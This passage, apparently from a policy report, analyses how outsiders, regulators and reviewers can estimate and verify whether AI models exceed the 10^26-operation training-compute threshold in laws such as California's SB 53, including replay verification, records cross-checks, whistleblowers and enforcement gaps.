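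### When a run is cut short

If the developer abandons its planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations after 4 × 10^25, it is a frontier developer until it stops the run, but its status afterwards is less clear. On the most natural reading, it drops out of the definition unless it has another frontier model, because it has used too little compute and no longer intends to use more. It could also be argued that the developer "initiated the training" of a frontier model and cannot undo that. Nelson Mullins advise that a company that qualifies because of a model remains subject to the act for that model, even if its later use of compute falls below the threshold. That advice supports continued coverage, though it fits a finished frontier model better than an abandoned run.

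The developer might still release the partly trained model, which at 4 × 10^25 operations would need no transparency report, even though the developer had planned a much larger model. But stopping early would not excuse a breach during the run. If the company had fired a safety employee in the second month for reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, the employee could still sue, and the original plan for the run would help show that the law applied at the time.

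## What outsiders can estimate without the developer's help

The developer holds the plans for training runs, the budgets and the training logs, so outsiders have to work from public material, such as a remark at a product launch, a price list, test scores or a satellite image of a data centre. Researchers use this material to estimate training compute. A few estimates nearly settle whether a model is above the state threshold of 10^26 operations, but most do not, usually because the margin of error is larger than the estimate's distance from the threshold.

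### Bounds and best guesses

To show that a model is covered, a regulator needs a lower bound above the threshold, meaning a figure that the true total is very unlikely to fall below. To accept a claim of non-coverage, it needs an upper bound below the threshold. A central estimate provides neither bound, so a best guess of 1.5 × 10^26 operations doesn't show that a model is covered if the true total could be a third of that.

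Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models. Its methods guide, *Estimation*, defines three grades of confidence, each with a 90% interval. The last two columns of the table below apply those intervals to the state threshold.

| Grade and interval | Typical basis | Central estimate needed to show coverage | Central estimate needed to support non-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident**, within a factor of 3 | Reported details, with at most a narrow assumption such as utilisation | Above 3 × 10^26 | Below 3.3 × 10^25 |
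| **Likely**, within a factor of 10 | Some details ambiguous, such as number precision | Above 10^27 | Below 10^25 |
| **Speculative**, within a factor of 31 | Credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | Above 3.1 × 10^27 | Below 3.2 × 10^24 |

Model C, at 9.2 × 10^25 operations, would be undecided on every row. If errors are equally likely in both directions, even a model that clears one of these limits has roughly a one in twenty chance of being on the other side of the threshold.

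Outside estimates also omit some training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final run of first-stage training. Epoch AI's estimates include later training but exclude work such as generating synthetic data. These omissions don't weaken a lower bound, because if the first stage alone took more than 10^26 operations, the full total did too, but they can leave an upper bound below the true total. An outsider who correctly put model C's first run at 7.2 × 10^25 would have missed the reinforcement learning and, on the broad reading of the state laws, the teacher's text, which together bring the total to 1.12 × 10^26.

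### Figures and hints from developers

The best outside estimates use the parameter count and number of training tokens that the developer has published. Meta disclosed both for Llama 3.1 405B, so outsiders can calculate its training compute without guessing about hardware. The total is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the state threshold. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, rarely publish these numbers.

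Some developers give a ratio to another model's compute instead of a total. Inflection, an American developer, said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, a figure OpenAI had not disclosed. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for its previous model, which performed worse, so Epoch AI's researchers used 10^25 for Inflection-2.5 as well. This moved the model from below the European threshold to right on it.

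Remarks about cost are even vaguer. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. To convert that into operations, an outsider has to assume a price per chip-hour, a utilisation rate and a number format. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10^25 operations, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, the top of which equals the state threshold.

### Price and speed as clues to size

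When a developer discloses nothing about a model's design, the price of using the model gives a rough upper limit on its size. At $3.60 per hour, a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second delivers at most 10^18 operations per dollar. A service that charges $1 for reading a million tokens can therefore use at most 10^12 operations per token without losing money. Since a forward pass takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token, the model has at most 500 billion active parameters. At 40% utilisation the limit falls to 200 billion, and if half the price is also profit, it falls to 100 billion. The limit does not hold if the company sells at a loss or pays less for its chips.

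Speed also gives outsiders a clue to a model's size, because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory to write a token. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so one chip could read model C's 200 billion active parameters, stored in one byte each, about 17 times per second. Eight chips could read them about 134 times per second. If customers saw 300 tokens per second, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the model was smaller, it was running on more chips, or the developer was using a small helper model to draft several tokens at a time.

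Even if outsiders knew a model's size, they would still need the number of training tokens to estimate its training compute. A model with 200 billion active parameters takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^26 on 100 trillion. Size is most useful for very small models. Epoch AI considers OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini likely to be below 10^25 operations because they are small, which would put them far below the state threshold.

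### Test scores as clues to compute

Models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate a model's training compute when it has little other information. For each benchmark, it collects scores from models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

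The researchers tested the method by holding out models with known compute and estimating their compute as if it were unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, when the true figure was 10^24. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gave 2.6 × 10^25, about a third too low. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, it gave 6.4 × 10^25. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of 5 in either direction, the true figure is between 1.3 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^26.

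Those tests used models about as efficient as the ones used to fit the curves. Developers keep finding better designs, data and training methods, so a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. An estimate from an older curve is then too high. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Suppose a curve fitted to models from 2024 gives 3 × 10^26 operations for a model released two years later. At that rate, the true total would be about 4.7 × 10^25, less than half the threshold. Epoch AI gives a faster rate, with the compute needed to develop a model falling to a third each year, which would bring the total down to 3.3 × 10^25.

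Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also avoided using the method on reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they run for each answer.

Test scores have become a misleading guide to training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had focused on reasoning training for a smaller model. By the article's rough estimate, such training can achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Anyone ranking the two models' compute by their coding scores would probably get the order wrong.

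Test scores are an unreliable lower bound on training compute because newer models can reach the same score with less. They are also an unreliable upper bound because a developer can spend a great deal of compute on a mediocre model, so a middling score doesn't prove that a model is below 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more first-stage training data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

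### Chips, power and spending

Hardware evidence avoids the problem of algorithmic progress because a chip's peak speed doesn't depend on how efficient the training method is. But outsiders have to find the chips and then establish which model was trained on them.

Sales records rarely show which developer uses the chips, because a cloud company usually buys them and rents them to developers. Nvidia told investors in a filing that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes this company to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but the filing gives neither the number of chips nor their location.

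Public records also miss most large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of more than 500 systems, assembled from public information, covers only 10–20% of those in existence. An outsider who adds up the known clusters a developer uses therefore cannot assume that the list is complete.

Researchers have matched GPT-4.5 to a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Using satellite images of the site and a third party's estimate, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile). At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, the two low values give 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the two high values give 5.6 × 10^26.

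That whole range is above the threshold, while the figure from test scores is below it. The hardware evidence deserves more weight. Epoch AI preferred it when estimating the run's cost, saying it knew more about the cluster and duration than about the total operations. Still, 1.2 × 10^26 is not a firm lower bound, because the same low values give 9.2 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation. The attribution to the Arizona site could also be wrong, in which case the calculation describes some other use of the chips.

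Outsiders can also estimate a developer's chip count from its power use. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined this figure with the mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling to estimate that OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

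Evidence about Anthropic is less consistent. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of its own. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, and adds that OpenAI's view of a competitor may have been biased.

### From a site's power to an upper bound

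Suppose a developer releases a model, and an outsider knows of one data centre where the developer could have trained it. Permits limit the site to 40 megawatts, and satellite images show that it opened 100 days before the release.

A server with H100s draws about 1,275 watts per chip, according to Epoch AI, and other computing equipment adds around 14%. Epoch AI assumes a further 8% for cooling and other overheads at an efficient site. That comes to about 1,570 watts per chip, so 40 megawatts would support roughly 25,500 chips, close to the size of model C's cluster. If they ran for all 100 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, they would perform 8.7 × 10^25 operations.

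This best guess is below the threshold. To get an upper bound, the outsider has to replace each typical value with the most generous one the evidence allows, then tighten it only where there is proof.

| What the outsider can establish | Most operations possible in 100 days |
|---|---|
| Only the power limit and dates; the chips could be Nvidia's newer GB200s | 9.4 × 10^26 |
| The chips are H100s | 5.4 × 10^26 |
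| The run also used 16-bit numbers throughout | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation was also no higher than 60% | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Cooling and other equipment also took their typical share of power | 1.3 × 10^26 |

None of these bounds supports a claim of non-coverage, although the central estimate seems to. Even an outsider who had established the chips, number format and power overheads would still have to show that average utilisation stayed below 46%, which requires measurements from inside the data centre.

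The method can confirm a much smaller developer's claim to be below the threshold. On the most generous assumptions in the table, a site needs about 4.2 megawatts to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, so a company confined to a 3-megawatt site could not have done it in that time. The comparison needs some margin, because chips seldom draw their full rated power. In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI assumes average draw is about three quarters of peak. At that ratio, an operator could install up to a third more chips than the ratings suggest.

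The bound also applies only to that site and those 100 days. The developer could have rented chips elsewhere or started from weights it trained in an older data centre.

A site's power doesn't provide a lower bound on training compute, because a 400-megawatt data centre could have been used for the whole period to answer customers' questions.

### Why a company's total does not reveal one model's share

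A large developer has far more compute than it needs to exceed the threshold. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI had more compute than that by the end of 2025, but it used some of it to serve about a billion users.

Research takes another large share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the latter two both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

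The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on the share of computing spending that went to released models. The company spent $141 million on research computing in a year. At $1.50 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, both favourable values within Denain and Wu's ranges, this would buy about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the total alone can't rule out a frontier model. But 22.6% of the spending is $32 million, which on the same assumptions would buy 2.7 × 10^25 operations for all of the company's released models together.

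An investigator could not safely apply one of these percentages to another company. They come from three developers, have wide margins of error, and measure dollars rather than operations. They also depend on estimates for individual models. MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run spending, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The OpenAI percentage includes the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, so using it to check an estimate for GPT-4.5 would be circular.

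Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, illustrates the difficulty of estimating training compute for a closed model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024 was equivalent to 209,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, that many H100s could perform about 6.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Opus 4 would have passed the state threshold if its training used 16% of that capacity, but not if it used 15%. Outsiders cannot determine the share from the fleet estimate.

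### Which models are above 10^26

xAI's Grok 3 is the strongest case. Epoch AI identifies it, on its release in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. The table gives the published estimates for models near or above the threshold, together with the hardware calculation for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Estimated operations | Main evidence | Position relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
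| **Grok 3** | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, available hardware and xAI's statements | Above, even if the estimate is three times too high |
| **Grok 4** | About 5 × 10^26 | Grok 3's resources and assumptions about how far xAI scaled them up | Probably above |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 1.5 × 10^26, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 | Comparison with smaller and rival models | Uncertain |
| **GPT-4.5** | 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores; 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 from hardware | Benchmarks; satellite images and reported dates | Probably above |
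| **GPT-5** | No figure; very likely less than GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's shift towards reasoning training | Uncertain |

Epoch AI labels its estimate of Grok 3's training compute "high-precision". If that label corresponds to its "Confident" grade, the lower bound of the estimate is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is the kind of bound a regulator would need. But much of the evidence came from xAI, which had publicised its cluster. A developer that wanted to claim its model was not covered would have less reason to disclose this kind of information.

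Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's statements are often vague. At 16-bit speed and the usual utilisation of 30% to 50%, those chip-hours give 2.6 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 operations, somewhat less than the published total. Reinforcement learning could reduce the figure further, since Denain and Wu assume it achieves only 5% to 20% utilisation. Even so, the total would fall under the threshold only if average utilisation were below about 11%. A larger risk is that the estimate of chip-hours is wrong. That estimate depends on the one for Grok 3, so the two models are not independent cases.

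Whether GPT-5 falls below the threshold depends on how much compute was used to train GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a model that took 20% less would be below the threshold, but if it took 4 × 10^26, GPT-5 could have taken half as much and still be above it.

After California enacted SB 53, *What is California's AI safety law?*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, stated that no current foundation model met the law's threshold, which it described as "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. The first claim conflicts with the estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4. The second is wrong even if those estimates are ignored, because the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, calculated from parameter and token counts Meta had published a year earlier, is within a factor of three of the threshold.

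The same article said that the law currently covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That is hard to reconcile with there being no frontier models, because each company would have had to be partway through training its first.

Outside knowledge of training compute has since fallen behind the models. Epoch AI projected from past trends that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, but such a projection doesn't identify which ones. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. Its *Data Insights* page listed ten new analyses between 16 September and 18 November 2026, and none estimated the training compute of a closed model released that year. One ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and second on an index of capabilities, but a capability ranking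 doesn't show how many operations either model took to train.

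## What a developer's own records can prove

A developer's ordinary business records contain the figures that outsiders have to guess. The developer needs these records to run the training, restart it after a failure and pay for it, so most of them exist whether or not anyone was thinking about the law. Their existence does not mean that a state has the power to obtain them.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
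|---|---|---|
| **Job-scheduler log** (from the program that assigns work to chips) | Which jobs ran, when, on how many chips, and who started them | What a job with an uninformative name was for |
| **Training configuration** | Active parameters, tokens per step, number format, and the weights the run started from | Whether the run went as planned |
| **Token counts** | How much text the model processed, including repeats | Tokens processed in other runs |
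| **Saved checkpoints** (copies of the weights made during training) | The number of parameters, and how far training had got at each save | Computation that never changed the weights |
| **Chip-hour accounts** | How much hardware time each project was charged for | Utilisation, and whether the right project was charged |
| **Cloud invoices** | How many chips the developer rented and at what price | What the chips did, and any chips the developer owns |
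| **Classification memo** | What the company counted, what it left out, and what it believed on that date | Whether its figures are right |

The memo is the only one of these records written with the law in mind. It is good evidence of the company's reasoning, especially if it predates the run or if earlier drafts gave a different total. But it can't prove the total, because its figures are only as reliable as the records behind them.

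### Making the figures agree

Suppose a reviewer has the file on model C's first training run. The configuration lists 200 billion active parameters and 15 million tokens per step, and the last checkpoint is from step 4,000,000. Multiplying tokens per step by the number of steps gives 60 trillion tokens, which matches the training log. With that token count, the architecture formula gives 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The scheduler log shows 25,000 chips running for 2,000 hours, or 50 million chip-hours. The invoice is for $180 million, which at $3.60 per chip-hour also comes to 50 million chip-hours.

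The architecture total implies 40% utilisation over those chip-hours, so measurements from the chips should show about the same. If they showed 50%, the chips would have performed 9 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would have to explain the extra 1.8 × 10^25. Recomputed activations might account for them, and the configuration would show whether recomputation was on. Tokens missing from the count would also account for them.

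Reinforcement learning added 2 × 10^25 operations. At 20% utilisation, this stage takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs $100 million, so the developer's full records should total 78 million chip-hours and $280 million.

The records will never match perfectly, because developers also pay for idle chips, failed jobs and short tests. The reviewer therefore has to state a margin in advance, and even one that sounds strict may be too wide. With a 10% margin, an invoice for $300 million would pass with $20 million unexplained. That $20 million buys 5.6 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation perform 8 × 10^24 operations, exactly enough to take model C from 9.2 × 10^25 to the state threshold. A 5% margin would leave room for 5.6 × 10^24 operations at that utilisation, too few to reach the threshold. A 30% margin would be acceptable for a model at 3 × 10^25, which is much further below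 the threshold.

Invoices and scheduler logs record the same chip-hours, so a reviewer can expect them to agree closely. A comparison with the architecture formula needs a wider margin because it depends on utilisation, the share of the chips' capacity that the training run used. Casper and colleagues argue that checking cost and compute figures against each other can guard against error or fraud, and this works best when another company issued the invoice. A developer with its own data centre has only purchase records and electricity bills, which show how much computing the site could have done.

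### What a consistent file can leave out

Agreement between the records shows that they describe the same work. It does not show that they describe all of it.

The developer made model C2 by training model C's weights for another 5 × 10^25 operations. A file on the second run alone would be internally consistent, at about 35 million chip-hours and $125 million. The only sign of the earlier 7.2 × 10^25 operations would be the line in the configuration that gives the starting weights. If the developer changed that line to claim a random start, all the totals would still agree. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, describes the same trick with data, in which a developer trains on a private dataset first and then on the declared one.

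The teacher model is harder to find because its work never appears in model C's runs. Generating 10 trillion tokens took 2 × 10^25 operations, or another 28 million chip-hours at 20% utilisation. The totals in model C's file add up without those hours, which the company might have charged to a general data project or to customer service, perhaps for good internal reasons.

A reviewer could trace the training text back to its sources and, if a dataset of 10 trillion tokens was generated internally, ask what produced it. The reviewer could also ask for the whole company's chip-hours and have the developer assign all of them to projects. That makes omission harder, but the list will be long, and most of the entries would truthfully be for work other than final training runs, which took only a minority of research computing at the companies that Denain and Wu studied.

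### Replaying part of the run

A developer can adjust its accounts after the fact to make them balance, but model weights are harder to fake because they result from millions of small updates, each of which depends on the one before. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using this dependence to verify compliance with rules on training, including limits on total compute. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints. An inspector would pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from the first of each pair on the stated data, and check whether the result was close to the second. An exact match is unrealistic because tiny rounding differences between chips accumulate.

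Replay costs far less than repeating the whole run. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of catching a cheat as at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

where s is the share of segments that the developer fabricated and k is the number that the inspector replays. The formula holds only if the developer has committed itself to the whole record before learning which segments the inspector will draw.

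Suppose model C's developer saved 1,000 checkpoints during the first run and hid 8 × 10^24 operations of extra training by doubling the work in 111 of the segments between them. If replaying an altered segment always reveals the change, replaying 20 segments chosen at random would catch the developer about 90% of the time. This takes a million chip-hours, or 2% of the run, and costs $3.6 million. Storing the checkpoints is also a burden, since Shavit notes that a single one may take terabytes.

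Checking random segments of a training run is unlikely to catch a developer who hid all the extra training between two neighbouring checkpoints. An inspector who checked 20 of 1,000 segments would find the right one only 2% of the time. The inspector therefore needs tests that take little compute, so that they can cover every segment and show which ones to examine closely.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, supplied some. One is to plot how far the weights moved between checkpoints, since undeclared training in a single segment tends to leave a spike. Another relies on a form of short-term memory. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For each checkpoint, the inspector measures

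memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the stated passage

If the stated data produced the stated weights, the model's memory of a passage should peak at the checkpoint right after it trained on that passage. In one experiment, researchers joined the first part of one training run to the later part of another, as a developer might to hide what came before. The weights jumped at the join, and the model's memory of earlier passages stopped abruptly there.

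The memory test cannot find extra data, because the inspector doesn't know which passages to test. Only the jump in the weights and the replay revealed it. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. This matters for copyright but less for a compute threshold, since a modest amount would rarely push a model over the threshold. More seriously, they suggest that a developer could shrink a suspicious jump by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

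Two further safeguards help detect false claims about a model's initial weights. Shavit would require developers to generate these weights from a short random seed with a public program, so that an inspector could regenerate them. A developer could not then report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped, and an inspector could immediately disprove the claim that model C2 started from random weights. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset, so changing a single item changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. This makes it very hard to construct a second, innocent-looking training history that ends at the same model.

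A developer might also leave out training done after the file ends. Comparing the last checkpoint in the file with the model on sale would reveal this.

### Scale and cost so far

The main experiments by Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 8.8 billion tokens, which took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations. Model C's first run used 11 million times as many. Later work has made replay require less computation and made it harder to fool, but has not come close to that scale.

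| Method | Largest language model, or other test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues (2023) | 124 million parameters in the main experiments; some tests at 1 billion | 1.3% of training compute for the new tests, plus any replay |
| *Verde* (2025) | 1 billion parameters | About 60% extra computing time, and at least one full repeat of the run |
| *OVIG* (2026) | Fine-tuning of Qwen3, an open model | 14.3% extra computation |
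| *Training Witnesses* (2026) | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| *SciCheck* (2026) | 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, none of them language models | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |

*Verde* (2025) removes the rounding differences by forcing different chips to produce bit-for-bit identical results. When two parties who ran the same program disagree, they can narrow the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it, which a referee can check. However, someone has to repeat the whole run, which for model C would cost $180 million for the first stage, not counting the extra 60%.

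*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how large the rounding differences normally are. The researchers compare gradients, the calculated directions of each update, and count only differences outside the normal range as deviations. This worked across ten types of graphics chip, so an inspector would not need the same hardware as the developer. No attack in their tests succeeded, even when they kept evidence only every 2,000 steps, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold. But they designed the method for customers who hire a firm to fine-tune a model under a procedure published in advance, and a developer under investigation has published no such procedure.

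*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes arguably the most practical method. A program runs alongside training and, at each update, adds a fingerprint of the weights and data to a signed record in which every entry depends on the previous one. It also replays occasional steps. At a 19% slowdown, model C's first run would have taken 99 days instead of 83. The developer has to install the program before training starts, so the method cannot settle a dispute about a model that already exists. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or take apart the program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines.

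Liu and Sharma set aside zero-knowledge proofs, which would prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. One such system took up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and model C has 20,000 times that many active parameters.

Most of *SciCheck*'s cost comes from the verifier's own complete training run, which serves as a reference for what genuine statistics look like. Nguyen and colleagues found that comparing a developer's statistics with this reference missed fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics, but replay caught them. This is a reason for a regulator with a limited budget to spend it on replay.

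These methods test whether a developer's stated training history is true, and the reviewer then calculates the model's total compute from that history. They miss compute that leaves no trace in any checkpoint, such as the compute used for discarded rollouts or by a teacher model to generate synthetic text. Replay would confirm that model C trained on 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, but the reviewer would still have to rely on the developer's accounts for the compute used to generate them.

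Another reason reinforcement learning is a weak point is that the model generates its own training data as it goes, so the developer cannot fix the data in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply for this reason. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which examines records of reinforcement learning, cautions that an unbroken record and an exact replay prove that nobody altered the record later and that it can be regenerated, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

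To catch training runs that a developer leaves out of its records, Shavit proposed having the chips themselves store evidence. Their built-in software would save a fingerprint of the weights in memory at random moments, and the developer would have to match each fingerprint to a transcript. An unreported run would leave fingerprints with no match. For a company with 100,000 chips, he calculated that inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, if each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the chosen limit, so an inspector who wanted to catch runs of 10^26 operations would have to set the limit at half that and check more chips.

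*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that such logging was one to five years away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that records made by secure hardware could also show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, but it treats private verification of finer training details as an open problem.

### Witnesses

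Until chips keep such records, the best protection against an incomplete file is someone else who knows what happened.

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented, of which type and for how long. A reviewer should get the invoice directly from the provider, since a developer could alter its own copy. A list from the provider of every account held by the developer and its affiliates may be more useful than the invoice, because it could reveal the chips that ran the teacher model or an unreported run. But the provider normally cannot see which model a customer was training, and a developer may use several providers. A provider that has invested in the developer, or belongs to the same group, is not an independent source.

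Chip suppliers can confirm deliveries to a developer that owns its data centres, but this shows only how much computing capacity the developer has. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends a registry that records who possesses each chip, when it changes hands and when it goes out of use. He also recommends purchase audits, modelled on money-laundering checks, and inspections at short notice. He is concerned with developers who deliberately hide large training operations. For a dispute over how an openly operating company counted its compute, purchase audits are probably the most useful of these measures, and they need no new technology.

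Financial auditors already test whether a company's computing bills are real and whether it recorded them in the right year. They have no reason to ask how many operations the chips performed or which model those operations were for. An auditor hired to check a model's compute total would need engineers as well as accountants, and access to projects not filed under that model.

Employees can supply information that other sources lack. The engineer who launched a training run knows which weights it started from, and someone on the data team knows which model (the "teacher") generated the synthetic text. Either could tell a regulator that a run is missing from the records, or identify the project under which the company counted the teacher's compute. But an employee may know only one part of a large project, and may not know how the company's lawyers counted its compute.

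*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, recommended clear protection for whistleblowers as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. SB 53's whistleblower protection binds only frontier developers, so an employee who reports that the company has wrongly placed itself below the threshold can rely on it only if the company is actually above the threshold, which may be the point in dispute. Otherwise the employee has to depend on general employment law.

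Rahman favours paying whistleblowers as well as protecting them. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the same share would be at most $300,000 for a single violation. Someone with a well-paid career in AI might not think that worth the risk.

### Trade secrets

Developers can fairly object that these records are valuable to competitors. The configuration reveals the model's design, the token counts reveal the size of its dataset, and the checkpoints are the product itself. Even the total number of operations can reveal the dataset's size. If a rival had worked out from price and speed that model C has 200 billion active parameters, it could use the first run's published total of 7.2 × 10^25 operations to calculate that the run used 60 trillion training tokens.

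This is a strong argument against publishing the records but a weak one against letting a reviewer see them. Most of the cross-checks on model C need only a few numbers from each document. An inspector could read the scheduler log and configuration at the developer's office, check the arithmetic and leave with a note of the result. Shavit proposes something similar for hardware, where inspectors would either visit the data centre or examine chips at a neutral site after the developer has removed sensitive parts such as storage.

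Replay needs the weights and the data, so it requires a sealed review. In Shavit's design, the developer first gives the inspector only hashes, short codes computed from each file. A hash does not reveal the file, but any later change to the file would change the hash. The developer then loads the files onto a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, replays the chosen segments and reports whether those segments passed.

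Building such a cluster for model C would be expensive. A million chip-hours of replay would occupy 1,000 chips for six weeks, and Shavit expects that keeping the equipment compatible with each developer's would be difficult. Choi and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement in which the developer reruns a chosen segment on its own chips and saves checkpoints much closer together. The inspector then picks a shorter segment between these checkpoints and repeats the process until the segment is small enough to replay independently. Confidentiality still needs attention, since the scheme from Su and colleagues, for example, does not keep the data private once a dispute begins.

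The public could receive a range instead of the total. If the developer announced only that model C's first run took between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the rival's estimate of its training tokens would run from 42 trillion to 83 trillion. A range that stops at the threshold is enough to settle whether the model is below it, provided that the range covers all the compute the law counts and that an independent reviewer has seen the figures behind it. Close to the threshold, the reviewer would also have to disclose how the developer treated the disputed items. Model C is above the threshold only if the compute the teacher model used to generate text counts, so a statement that model C is "below 10^26" would conceal the developer's decision to leave that compute out.

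## How states can contest a classification, and what happened in California in 2026

A developer's records can settle most disputes about training compute, but a state must first suspect that something is wrong and then obtain the records. SB 53 gives California no power to inspect a developer's files. The act is also arguably circular, because its disclosure duties bind only developers above the compute threshold, and a developer that places itself below the threshold need not tell anyone. The rules on false statements, penalties and whistleblowers, which might expose or punish a mistake, also apply only above the threshold. So if a developer wrongly decides that it is not covered, the state has no filing to check and no obvious reason to investigate.

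### Testing the argument against SB 53

The point about disclosure is almost entirely right. Under the California law, every duty to publish or report applies to "a frontier developer" or "a large frontier developer". The only record-keeping rule requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted information for five years, so no developer has to keep records of compute.

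One small exception is that the Office of Emergency Services must give the public, as well as developers, a way to report a critical safety incident. A company attacked by an AI model could therefore file a report even if the model's developer considered itself exempt. But the report has to explain why the incident qualifies, and a victim would rarely know whether the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public.

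The rule on false statements may not cover a false compute figure, even from a company above the threshold. It prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. Suppose a company announces that its model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, knowing that the true total is 1.1 × 10^26. The rule applies to the company because it is a frontier developer, but a court might decide that a statement about compute isn't a statement about catastrophic risk. The state would have a better case if the company had said that the model was too small to pose such a risk. The rule also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect a developer that took a defensible position on an unsettled question, such as whether to count the compute used to generate a teacher model's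 text.

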